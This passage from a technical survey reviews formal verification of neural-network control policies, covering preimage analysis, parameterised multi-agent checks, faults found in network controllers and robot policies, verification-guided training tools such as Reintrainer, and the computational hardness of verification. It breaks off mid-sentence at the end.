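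They don't replace the earlier kind of requirement, because a policy that ignores its inputs satisfies them all.

### Computing every violation

When a symbolic property is false, the verifier returns one counterexample. This does not reveal whether the violations fill a small corner of the region or most of it. Preimage analysis computes the whole set of inputs that lead to a given kind of output:

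Γ = {x in X : N(x) is in Y}.

If Y contains all the outputs that break Q, then Γ contains all the counterexamples in X. A property with precondition P therefore holds exactly when no input in Γ satisfies P. This makes it possible to fill in a template without rerunning the verifier for each value.

For example, the tent-shaped policy exceeds 1.9 exactly when x is between 0.95 and 1.1. The template "N(x) ≤ 1.9 whenever x is within 0.1 of c" therefore holds when the window from c − 0.1 to c + 0.1 avoids that interval, which means c is at most 0.85 or at least 1.2. One computation gives both breakpoints, which a binary search could have missed because the template is not nested. However, if the limit of 1.9 changes, Γ must be recomputed.

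Computing Γ exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so most tools approximate it. An inner approximation contains only inputs in Γ, and an outer approximation contains all of Γ. If Γ is the set of violations, every input in the inner approximation is a real violation, and the property is proven for every input outside the outer approximation. *PREMAP* (2024) computes both. For a controller that parks a vehicle, the exact method took more than 3,100 seconds for each of four actions, while PREMAP took just over one second for each approximation. Its inner approximations covered 92% to 96% of the true volume, and its outer approximations were 6% to 10% too large.

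In the survey by Marzari and colleagues, PREMAP, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe were also far faster than the exact method on VCAS, the aircraft controller. The survey's figures come from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RF-ProVe. The survey describes the sets as unsafe regions, but in the original experiments each is the set of states in which the policy chooses a particular action, which is not necessarily unsafe. The figures therefore measure how well the tools map a policy's behaviour, not how often these policies fail.

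The paper also reports how many pieces each tool needs to describe the set. An engineer can read 15 boxes, each a list of input ranges, but could hardly read 5,000.

| Task | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 131 | 15 | 122 | 15 |
| Cart-pole | – | 66 | 72 | 22 |
| LunarLander | – | 97 | 440 | 42 |
| Dubins rejoin | – | 1,002 | 4,929 | 136 |

RF-ProVe gets its boxes from decision trees. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small trees to predict which inputs belong to Γ. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those in which every sample belongs to Γ. A box with few samples may look pure by luck, so the tool makes sure it has tested at least

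n = ln(0.001)/ln(0.995) ≈ 1,379

random inputs in each one. If less than 99.5% of a box belonged to Γ, the chance that all 1,379 inputs did would be below 0.1%. Without this check, about 3.5% of the volume that RF-ProVe returned for LunarLander was wrong. With it, the error was 0.3%.

The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. With 136 boxes, the chance that at least one is less pure than claimed could be much higher than 0.1%. Testing about 2,360 inputs per box would bring this combined risk down to 0.1%.

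### Any number of agents

Some systems contain many copies of the same policy, and nobody knows in advance how many. In a robot swarm, for example, robots may join or leave at any time. The number of agents, n, is left open and has no upper limit, so an engineer could never check every value separately.

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) shows how to cover all values of n with a few checks. In its model, a neural network interprets each agent's situation, and ordinary code then determines which actions are available. An agent can observe which actions the group took, but not how many agents took each one.

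Because the agents cannot count one another, the verifier does not need to track how many there are. To check a property about m particular agents, the method keeps those m and replaces all the others with a single artificial agent, which records the states that at least one of the replaced agents occupies. Kouvaros and colleagues prove that this simplified system can do everything that a system with more than m agents can do. They also prove that, for any fixed number of steps, some real system with enough agents can do everything the simplified one can. So if a property holds in every possible run of the simplified system and in every run with exactly m agents, it holds for any number of agents from m upwards.

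Their example is a game in which a colony needs a guard. Every agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. Guarding costs 2 points, and resting restores 1 if another agent is guarding. If nobody guards, every agent loses 3. They trained a network with eight ReLUs on a colony of four agents, then asked whether any two agents could both still be alive after k steps.

Under the game's rules, this is possible with two agents for k = 2 but not for k = 3. If the agents take turns guarding, their health goes from (3, 3) to (1, 4) and then to (2, 2). At that point, guarding would kill the guard, and resting together would kill both.

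With three agents, the verifier found that survival was possible for every k it tried, up to 5. The rules would let three agents take turns forever, with (2, 4, 2) leading to (3, 2, 3), then to (1, 3, 4) and back to (2, 4, 2). Three is a breakpoint in n, which Kouvaros and colleagues call an emergence threshold because the property holds from there upwards. An extra agent can copy an existing one, so whatever is possible in a small colony is also possible in a larger one.

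They also asked whether the agents survive in every possible run. The agents do not always survive even one step, because all of them may choose to rest at the start.

Checking larger colonies directly soon became impractical. With six agents and four steps, the verifier had no answer after an hour. Checking the simplified system can also be slow. One check with three named agents and five steps took 37 minutes. The method also requires all agents to be identical and covers only a fixed number of steps.

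## What have these checks found in trained controllers?

Some of the clearest results concern controllers for computer networks. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL 1.0 to check ten requirements across Aurora, Pensieve (which picks the resolution of streamed video) and DeepRM (which schedules jobs on a computing cluster). They found counterexamples to six requirements and proved one. For the other three, they found no violation within the number of decisions they could check.

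### Pensieve: low resolution on a fast connection

Pensieve, whose network has 384 units, fetches video in four-second segments. If every segment downloads in less than four seconds and the buffer holds at least four seconds of video, Pensieve should not stream the whole video at the lowest resolution. Eliyahu and colleagues checked this requirement on runs of two to eight decisions and found a violation at every length. In the longest one, a viewer with a fast connection gets a 36-second video in which every segment after the first has the lowest resolution.

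They also required that Pensieve not keep choosing higher resolutions when downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty. They found no violation at any of the same lengths, though the longest check took about an hour. They suspect the reward explains the difference. It heavily penalises interruptions in playback, so training discouraged risky choices much more than needlessly cautious ones.

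The requirement that Amir and colleagues later proved for slow connections rules out only the highest of the six resolutions, so a policy that always chose the second highest would still satisfy it.

### DeepRM: one bias behind three verdicts

DeepRM's network has only 20 neurons. In the version Eliyahu and colleagues checked, the cluster has 10 units of processing power and 10 of memory, and the queue holds up to five jobs. A small job needs one unit of each resource for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps. At each decision, the network either starts a job from the queue or waits.

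| Situation | Required action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Half the resources in use, five small jobs queued | start a job | proven |
| All resources free, one large job queued | start it | falsified |
| No resources free, five small jobs queued | wait | falsified |
| No resources free, five large jobs queued | wait | falsified |

(One sentence in the paper describes the proven requirement as the one about a single large job, but the follow-up work on whiRL 2.0 confirms that it concerns small jobs.)

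The counterexamples alone do not show whether these failures are rare exceptions, so Amir and colleagues let the resource levels take any value. They proved that whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, the network scores starting the second job higher than waiting, so it never waits with such a queue, even when the cluster is full.

The same bias explains why the one proven requirement holds. DeepRM starts a small job when there is room for it, but it would also try to start one when there is no room. The proof in the first row of the table is correct, but an engineer who had checked only that requirement would have been misled about how the scheduler behaves.

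The harm this bias does depends on the software around the network. Eliyahu and colleagues note that some of the systems they studied include sanity checks that override the network's worst decisions. If the cluster rejects a job that does not fit, the bias may do little damage.

### Aurora's eight properties

Eliyahu and colleagues found two counterexamples for Aurora. In the first, network conditions are excellent, yet Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there, so the transfer is very slow even though the link has spare capacity. In the second, packet loss is heavy and fluctuating on a link with a shallow buffer. Aurora's output is exactly zero, so it keeps sending at a rate that loses at least half of its packets.

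Yang and colleagues checked the same four requirements with Reinfier and added four robustness properties. In the table, i is the latency gradient, l the latency ratio and r the sending ratio.

| Inputs | Requirement | Reinfier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| i from −0.01 to 0.01, l from 1 to 1.01, r = 1 | eventually change the rate | proven |
| the same | eventually speed up | falsified |
| i from −0.01 to 0.01, l from 1 to 1.01, r from 2 to 100 | slow down at every decision | falsified |
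| the same | eventually slow down | falsified |
| i = 2, l within 0.01 of 2, r within 0.01 of 10 | output moves by at most 0.05 | proven |
| i within 0.01 of −0.7, l within 0.01 of 0.5, r = 1 | output moves by at most 0.05 | falsified |
| i within 0.005 of 0, l within 0.005 of 1.05, r up to 20 too high | output moves by at most 1 | falsified |
| i and l as in the previous row, r up to 0.05 too low | output moves by at most 0.3 | falsified |

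Two of the eight properties hold, and both are weaker than they appear. The first requires only that Aurora change its rate in excellent conditions, so a policy that lowers its rate on an empty link satisfies this property but violates the second.

The robustness property that holds is the only one of the four that allows no change in the latency gradient. Aurora reacted most strongly to this measurement in Yang and colleagues' other experiments, so keeping it constant probably made the property easier to satisfy.

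The three robustness failures are not clear evidence of a fault either, since two involve impossible readings and the third involves readings that would normally call for a strong reaction. The failures in rows two to four are more serious because they involve ordinary situations in which the right action is obvious. (Both versions of whiRL disagree with Reinfier about the fourth row, and whiRL 2.0 also disagrees about the second.)

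Longer training would probably not have fixed these problems. Eliyahu and colleagues trained Aurora for seven episodes and checked it along the way. The requirements that the finished network satisfied already held after the first episode, and the others never held. The researchers suggest that a network quickly learns to avoid whatever the reward penalises heavily, and may never learn to meet the other requirements.

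Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same reward as the original. They then looked for conditions in which each copy failed to slow down despite packet loss. Some copies failed only when the highest of the recorded sending ratios was at least twice the lowest, meaning that the loss fluctuated. For others, only the absolute level of the ratios mattered. An operator whose links lose packets in bursts would care about this difference but could not detect it from the reward.

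### Choosing between 780 robot policies

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used such differences to select a policy. Their robot, a small wheeled Turtlebot, has to reach a target without a map. Its network takes nine inputs: seven laser distance readings, spaced 30 degrees apart, and the target's distance and direction. The network has two layers of 16 ReLUs and selects one of three actions: moving forward, turning left or turning right.

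The policies were trained with three algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), using 52 random seeds for each. Saving five versions of the policy from each seed gave 780 policies in all. Every policy had reached the target in at least 96% of attempts during training, so the success rate gave little reason to prefer any of them.

Three of the properties checked concern collisions. They require that the policy not choose "forward" when an obstacle is so close that moving forward would hit it and the other readings show that the robot could safely turn. The obstacle may be directly ahead, or 30 degrees to the left or right.

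The other three concern loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever, either alternating between left and right or always turning the same way. Each turn is 30 degrees, the same as the spacing of the lasers, so a turn shifts the readings by one place and adds one new reading. After a left and a right turn, or after 12 turns the same way, the readings are the same as at the start. Since the policy always chooses the same action for the same input, the loop never ends.

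| Fault found | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 of 260 | 255 of 260 | 196 of 260 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 of 260 | 254 of 260 | 197 of 260 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 of 260 | 252 of 260 | 207 of 260 |
| Alternating left and right | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
| Full circles to the left | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
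| Full circles to the right | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

The totals in the last two rows are smaller because about 29% of the 12-step checks returned no result, nearly always because they reached the 12-hour limit. The collision checks usually took seconds.

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. PPO had produced the other two. To choose between them, Amir, Corsi and colleagues measured how close an obstacle directly ahead could be before each policy would no longer move forward safely. They used binary search to locate this breakpoint to within a centimetre. One policy needed twice as much space as the other. The one that needs less space is the better choice because it can take shorter routes and is more likely to reach targets close to obstacles.

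Tests on a physical robot also confirmed that the faults were real. Whether a policy gets stuck in a loop can depend heavily on the surroundings. In one simulated example, the robot turns left and right forever in an open area, but the same policy drives it to the target when there is one extra obstacle 30 degrees to its left.

A gradient-based attack, which takes less computation than verification, missed many of the faults. The attack repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to a violation. It found 1,421 collision faults, while the verifier found 2,126.

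Policies can also lose good behaviour during training, as Pensieve did in the diffRL study. In some families, an earlier saved version provably avoided full circles and a later one did not. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO.

### Spacecraft and cars

More recent work has produced proofs for whole manoeuvres. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a neural network that steers one spacecraft to dock with another in two dimensions. The programme's team and researchers at Stanford proved that the spacecraft eventually docks from any starting point within a bounded region, and that it never docks faster than a safe speed. They consider this close to the limit of current methods, which can handle only a few inputs and actions and fairly simple physics.

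In 2026, Kresse and colleagues studied their cell-based controllers on three tasks. When a controller failed the safety check, they changed its action in selected cells and repeated the check.

In the cruise-control task, a car must never hit the slower car ahead. All five controllers needed changes before they could be proved safe for unlimited time. The proofs cover about 96% of the starting states, within a set distance, from which braking could still prevent a crash. The changes also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

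The second task was a docking benchmark with a 12-kilogram spacecraft. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) also adapts this benchmark. Kresse and colleagues proved that three controllers keep the spacecraft safe until it docks. For the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation, they had to change 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

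The failed check on the third task, Car2D, is hard to interpret. The original controller caused no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis reported a possible violation after three steps, so the verdict was "unknown". Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and made a proof possible. The simulated runs had almost never entered several of those cells, so Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the changes removed a rare failure or only made the controller easier to verify.

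### High scores, small networks

A policy can earn a perfect score and still violate a simple property. Yang and colleagues trained a cart-pole policy in the usual way, and it earned the maximum reward of 500 in all 100 test episodes. Their property requires the policy to push the cart to the right when the cart is near the left end of its track and moving right, with the pole leaning and falling to the right. Reinfier found a state that meets these conditions in which the policy does not push right.

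The policy had not violated this property during training either. A policy that balances the pole well rarely lets it lean so far near the end of the track, so the reward provides little information about what to do there. The fault would matter if something outside the policy's control, such as a knock, put the cart in that position.

Most of these networks are tiny by modern standards. The robot's has 32 ReLUs, Aurora's has 48 and the cart-pole network has 512. Eliyahu and colleagues list 13 learned controllers and optimisers for computer systems, most with between 20 and about 1,500 units. They argue that such networks can be small because experts have reduced the raw data to a few meaningful measurements, which also make requirements easier to write. A robot that steers by camera usually needs a larger network and has requirements that are harder to write, so these results may not carry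 over to it.

The robot study found faults in 99.7% of its 780 trained policies. Those policies came from 156 training runs on one task, with one network design and one reward formula, so the figure may not apply to trained policies in general. The percentage also depends on how many kinds of fault the researchers looked for. It would have been 96% if they had checked only the three collision properties.

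Adding up verdicts across studies doesn't give a reliable general failure rate, because researchers choose controllers that their tools can handle and write the requirements themselves. Eliyahu and colleagues also had to alter and retrain the systems they studied, and they warn readers to take the negative results "with a grain of salt". Totals can also count the same failure twice. DeepRM breaks two requirements because of one bias, and any counterexample to "Aurora eventually slows down" also refutes "Aurora slows down at every decision". To estimate a general failure rate, someone would have to sample controllers in actual use and set the requirements before running the verifier.

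## Can the results be used to train a policy that satisfies the property?

When a verifier falsifies a property, an engineer can use the results to adjust the training, train the policy further, and verify it again. Engineers usually repeat this until the verifier has proved every required property. The guarantee comes from the final proof, so the adjustments only have to make the policy more likely to satisfy the properties.

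### Trainify: splitting the states

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) adjusts how finely the policy distinguishes between states. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the limits of the current box instead of the exact state, so the policy takes the same action everywhere in a box. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to climb out of a valley, one box might contain all positions from 0 to 0.2 and all velocities from 0 to 0.02.

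For each box, Trainify computes a range that contains every possible next state, and links the box to every box the range overlaps. A model checker can then search the resulting graph. The method requires only one action per box, so a large network is no harder to verify than a small one.

If the property fails, Trainify halves the boxes where it fails, but only along the features that appear in the property, and then continues training. For example, a box covering positions from 0 to 0.2 is split at 0.1. Trainify also splits boxes where the failure may be spurious, which adds extra rounds.

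In the original tests on six control tasks, Trainify's policies satisfied the property in all 16 combinations of network and property, compared with eight for ordinary training. This exaggerates the difference, because in the other eight cases for ordinary training, the verifier could not handle the property in six and returned "unknown" in two. Simulation found violations in three of those eight.

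### Reintrainer: measuring the gap

Yang and colleagues' training tool, Reintrainer, leaves the states alone and adjusts the reward. After each round of training, Reinfier checks the properties. If one is false, Reintrainer replaces a number in it with a parameter z and runs a breakpoint search. The gap is the distance from the required value to the nearest breakpoint:

gap = min |z_required − z_breakpoint|.

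In Yang and colleagues' example, the requirement is N(x) > 0 whenever x > 0. Reintrainer changes the postcondition to N(x) > a and searches for a between −10 and 0. If the policy satisfies only N(x) > −5, the breakpoint is −5 and the gap is |0 − (−5)| = 5. If more training raises the breakpoint to −2, the gap falls to 2. The original property is still falsified, but the policy is closer to satisfying it.

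If there is no breakpoint between −10 and 0, the search widens to −40. Reintrainer uses only one parameter because searching over several would take too long. By default, the parameter is the lower limit on a continuous action or, if the actions are discrete, on the first state feature.

### From distance to penalty

Reintrainer reduces the reward whenever the policy violates the property during training. The penalty is larger when the state is deeper inside the region that the precondition describes. In Mountain Car, the property forbids accelerating to the left when the position is between −0.6 and −0.4 and the velocity is between 0.03 and 0.07.

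For each feature j, a depth dⱼ rises from 0 at the edge of the region to 1 in the middle. Velocity is an exception because 0.07 is the car's top speed, so the only way out is to slow down. Its depth therefore rises all the way from 0.03 to 0.07. Reintrainer combines the depths as

distance = √(Σ ρⱼ·dⱼ²) / Σ ρⱼ,

where the weight ρⱼ is the policy's sensitivity to feature j, measured at the edge of the region. With both weights set to 1, the distances are:

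| Position | Velocity | Depth in position | Depth in velocity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| −0.41 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

Sensitivity also shifts the "middle" towards the more sensitive edge. If the output is three times as sensitive at −0.6 as at −0.4, the middle moves from −0.5 to −0.55.

The formula does not quite measure the distance to the edge. At position −0.4 and velocity 0.05 it gives 0.25, although the slightest move to the right would take the car out of the region and end the penalty.

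Reintrainer multiplies the distance by a factor for the action, usually a constant, and by a second factor that grows with the gap. In the Pendulum experiment described below, the gap factor was 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which is 0.5 for a gap of 0 and about 0.99 for a gap of 5.

If a property spans several steps, the mistake may have happened before the violation, so Reintrainer also adjusts the rewards for earlier steps. Let Fₜ be the penalty at step t, written as a negative number. For a property about avoiding an action, the reward added at step t is

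F̃ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ + μ·F̃ₜ₊₁,

where γ is the discount factor (Yang and colleagues write λ) and μ is a small number. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose the only violation is at step 10, with F₁₀ = −1, γ = 1 and μ = 0.1. Step 11 then gets +1, step 10 gets −0.9, step 9 gets −0.09 and step 8 gets −0.009. Properties about reaching a goal use a similar formula, shifted by one step.

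Penalties have no effect if the policy never violates the property during training, as happened with cart-pole. In such cases, Reintrainer adds some counterexamples to the stored experience the policy learns from.

### How well did Reintrainer do?

Yang and colleagues compared Reintrainer with Trainify and ordinary training on the six tasks from the Trainify paper, with one property per task. In Pendulum, the policy has to swing a pendulum upright. B1 and B2 are small mathematical systems that have to reach a target, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside. The rewards below are means and standard deviations over 100 episodes.

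| Task | Hidden layers | Reintrainer | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 256 | −101.9 ± 7.4 | −103.8 ± 13.2 | −103.8 ± 9.4 |
| Cart-pole | 2 × 256 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Pendulum | 300 and 400 | −132.9 ± 85.8 | −328.9 ± 189.7 | −142.9 ± 86.2 |
| B1 | 2 × 20 | −119.1 ± 1.0 | −122.0 ± 0 | −122.0 ± 0 |
| B2 | 2 × 20 | −20.8 ± 1.0 | −23.7 ± 0.7 | −20.9 ± 0.9 |
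| Tora | 3 × 100 and 3 × 200 | −50 ± 0 | −50 ± 0 | −50 ± 0 |

The verdicts and total training times were:

| Task | Reintrainer | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | proven, 878 s | falsified, 443 s | falsified, 197 s |
| Cart-pole | proven, 192 s | falsified, 153 s | falsified, 60 s |
| Pendulum | proven, 809 s | proven, 5,923 s | proven, 150 s |
| B1 | proven, 84 s | proven, 304 s | proven, 80 s |
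| B2 | proven, 140 s | proven, 25 s | proven, 54 s |
| Tora (two networks) | proven, 491 and 751 s | falsified, 716 and 797 s | falsified, 33 and 48 s |

Only Reintrainer satisfied all six properties. Ordinary training already satisfied three of them, so the evidence that Reintrainer helps comes from the other three. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reward adjustments may not be enough for more complex properties.

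They also say that Reintrainer earned significantly higher rewards in all cases, but the three methods tied on cart-pole and Tora. On Pendulum, Reintrainer led ordinary training by 10 points, with a standard error of about 12. Its lead was clearly larger than the variation between episodes only on B1. The comparison also appears to use one trained policy per method and network, so luck in training may explain some of the differences.

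Trainify did much worse here than in its own paper. In that paper, it earned a reward of −131 on Pendulum, with a different network, and satisfied what appears to be the same Tora property with the same two network sizes. (Yang and colleagues print Tora's safe interval as 1.50 to 1.50, presumably meaning −1.50 to 1.50.) It is hard to know how much of Reintrainer's advantage over Trainify would remain in an independent rerun.

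### Which parts of the penalty help?

Yang and colleagues also tested each part of the penalty on Pendulum, training 20 policies for each version. The standard deviations in this table measure variation between policies.

| Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | −146.5 ± 7.4 |
| Constant, −2 per violation | −153.7 ± 6.9 |
| Sum of distances to the nearest edges | −152.9 ± 10.6 |
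| Combined distance, all weights 1 | −148.6 ± 10.4 |
| Combined distance, weighted by sensitivity | −151.9 ± 9.7 |
| The same, scaled by the gap | −144.8 ± 9.6 |

The full method clearly outperformed a constant penalty, but its lead over ordinary training was only 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Weighting by sensitivity seems to have slightly worsened the results. Yang and colleagues suggest that training was too short for the weighting to help, since learning starts after 10,000 steps and can produce a good policy by 17,000.

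Scaling by the gap probably helped, but perhaps only because it makes every penalty smaller. A smaller constant penalty might have done as well. Pendulum is also a poor choice for this test because ordinary training already produced a policy that satisfied the property. The results therefore indicate how much each penalty reduces the reward, but not whether it helps a policy satisfy a property that it would otherwise violate.

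### Does the extra reward change the best policy?

Yang and colleagues claim, based on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, that their extra reward does not change which policy is optimal. The theorem guarantees this for extra reward of the form γψ(s′) − ψ(s), where s and s′ are successive states and ψ assigns a fixed score to each state. Over a long run, the discounted terms cancel and leave only −ψ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the policy, so no policy gains an advantage.

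Reintrainer's extra reward has this form only approximately. The proof drops the term μ·F̃ₜ₊₁ because μ is small, without calculating the effect. It also treats the penalty as a score for the state, although the penalty also depends on the action. In the same Mountain Car state, accelerating left incurs a penalty and accelerating right does not, so no single value of ψ fits both. For Pendulum, whose property concerns single decisions, Yang and colleagues did not adjust earlier steps, so the penalty only lowers the reward and the theorem does not apply.

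An extra reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged is not always desirable. With such a reward, the can-collecting robot would still do best to search on a low battery. The reward could at most influence which of several equally good policies the training finds, which may be enough for cart-pole but not for the robot.

### Do counterexamples help?

König, Marton and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test in *VESPA*, training decision trees instead of neural networks. Their tool traces each failure back to earlier states and starts half of the next training episodes there. For comparison, they ran the same loop with every episode starting from the usual states.

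On a version of Mountain Car, 53 of 60 runs with counterexamples produced a proven policy, compared with 46 of 60 without them. Most of the success therefore came from repeated training and verification, and the counterexamples helped modestly. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proven safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 with counterexamples and at least 85.2 without. No run reached the required 200 steps, and most ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The longer proofs came with a lower average reward, which fell from 496 to 423 with counterexamples and to 477 without.

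Counterexamples are most useful when failures are rare. One cart-pole policy with a nearly perfect reward failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, and ordinary training would hardly ever visit those 12.

Other studies also report faster training. Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, use the verifier to correct the policy's mistakes during training. In the grid-based games Frozen Lake and Sokoban, this reduced the number of training episodes by 70% in the best case. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains a safety certificate instead of a policy. On Pendulum, training on whole unsafe regions took 1,563 ± 111 iterations to reach a verified certificate, compared with 1,934 ± 506 for training on randomly sampled counterexamples.

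In counterexample-guided training, it is not obvious which points to sample, or how many. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, therefore put the verifier's bounds directly into the training objective. They compute which states the system might reach, then penalise bounds that are too wide and any overlap between those states and obstacles. Two of their policies behaved almost identically, but the one trained with the heavier penalty on wide bounds was much easier to verify. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* calls this approach certified training and notes that it can be combined with counterexamples. Despite the name, a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy satisfies the property, so this must still be proved.

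### Why every new policy needs a new proof

Training changes weights that affect many inputs at once, so correcting one mistake can cause another. The tent-shaped policy N(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) satisfies N(x) ≥ 1 for every x from 1 to 2, but it violates N(x) ≤ 1.5 because its peak is 2. Reducing the first weight from 2 to 1.5 fixes the violation by lowering the peak to 1.5. But it also lowers N(2) from 1 to 0, so the first property no longer holds. An engineer therefore has to recheck every property after each round of training, including those the verifier had already proved. The diffRL study found such reversals in Pensieve.

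König and colleagues guard against this on cart-pole by keeping a new policy only if the verifier proves it safe for at least as many steps as the old one. This prevents the proven number of steps from falling but does not ensure that the loop ever succeeds. Kresse and colleagues note that fine-tuning generally does not guarantee progress or termination. In their cruise-control task, fine-tuning on counterexamples eventually led to a proof, but it changed about 97% of the controller's actions, compared with 8% for their local repairs. They also tried STLGym, a fine-tuning tool that does not require users to specify in advance which states make a crash unavoidable. After 200,000 more training steps, every one of its controllers still crashed at least once in simulation.

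A proof can also stop applying when the environment changes, even if the policy stays the same. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, study obstacles that appear after deployment. They keep the old policy and safety certificate everywhere except in a small region around the obstacle. In that region, they first try to repair only the certificate, and change the policy if that fails. They then verify the new region and the transitions into and out of it. This worked in every case they tried on B1, B2, Mountain Car and Pendulum, and reduced reward by 16.2% on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where retraining succeeded, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average.

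## How does the cost grow, and can work be shared between cases?

Katz and colleagues showed in the Reluplex paper that deciding a single concrete case for a ReLU network is NP-hard. A verifier that could decide every case quickly could also quickly solve many logic and scheduling problems that have no known fast method. In the worst case, the running time of every known complete verifier grows exponentially with network size.

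### A logic puzzle inside a network

The proof turns one of these puzzles, 3SAT, into a verification problem. A 3SAT puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether any choice of values makes every clause true. For example, A = true, B = false and C = false solves

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C).

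With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to consider.

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false, so "not A" becomes 1 − A. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses two building blocks:

clause(r₁, r₂, r₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

bool(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5

The first equals 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The second stops fractions from counting as solutions. It equals 0 when x is 0 or 1, and is negative in between.

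Let N(x) be the sum of all these blocks, and let m be the number of clauses. N(x) reaches m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property

∀x: 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i ⇒ N(x) < m

is therefore false exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and any counterexample is a solution. In the example, the input (1, 0, 0) gives N = 2, which equals the number of clauses.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard even when the network has only one hidden layer and one output, as this one does. It also stays hard if each unit has at most two inputs, according to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to very narrow networks by packing all the variables into the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example,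 true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, or about 0.453. A policy with few inputs is therefore not necessarily easy to verify.

Computing the exact set of violating inputs is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of such a puzzle. In the network above, each solution corresponds to exactly one counterexample, so counting the counterexamples would also count the solutions. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. If each clause has two parts instead of three, fast methods can find a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to count them all.

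### Why many cases are easier than that

These results describe the worst case, and trained policies are often much easier to verify. An ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states, yet three tools in the 2025 competition decided every ACAS Xu case within two minutes.

One reason is that many ReLUs never change state within the region a case covers. A ReLU is unstable if the verifier's bounds allow its input to be either negative or positive, and stable otherwise. In the tent-shaped policy, ReLU(x − 1) is unstable on [0, 2] but stable on [0, 1]. In the 3SAT network, every ReLU is unstable.

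Running times are still hard to predict, even for similar cases. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) collected 680 queries about safety certificates for a spacecraft with a learned controller. The Marabou verifier solved 189 of them within five seconds but could not finish two others in 20 minutes.

### How the factors combine

Verification takes more computation with more unstable ReLUs, a wider input region, a greater verification depth k or more parameter values. Suppose a policy has 10 unstable ReLUs in a narrow region and 14 in a wider one, and an engineer wants to check five successive decisions for two parameters with ten values each.

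| Check | Unstable ReLUs | Combinations per case | Cases | Total combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, narrow region | 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| One decision, wider region | 14 | 16,384 | 1 | 16,384 |
| Five decisions, wider region | 70 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| The same, for every parameter value | 70 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 100 | 1.2 × 10²³ |

At a million combinations per second, the first check takes a millisecond and the last takes almost four billion years. Most of this growth comes from the extra decisions, which add unstable ReLUs. Each unstable ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so the extra decisions multiply the work by about 10¹⁷, while the parameter values multiply it by 100.

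A real verifier does not go through all of them. If its bounds settle every branch after it has fixed 20 of the 70 ReLUs, each case has at most 2²⁰ branches, or about a million, and all 100 cases take less than two minutes. So whether a check is practical depends mostly on how early the bounds become tight enough, which nobody can work out from the size of the network.

### Sharing work between parameter values

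In a nested template, the result for one case determines the results for many others, so the verifier can skip those. A search along the boundary therefore needs to run at most 19 of the 100 cases above.

Verifiers normally start each remaining case from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues changed Marabou so that it remembers conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states that it has shown cannot lead to a violation. Take the template

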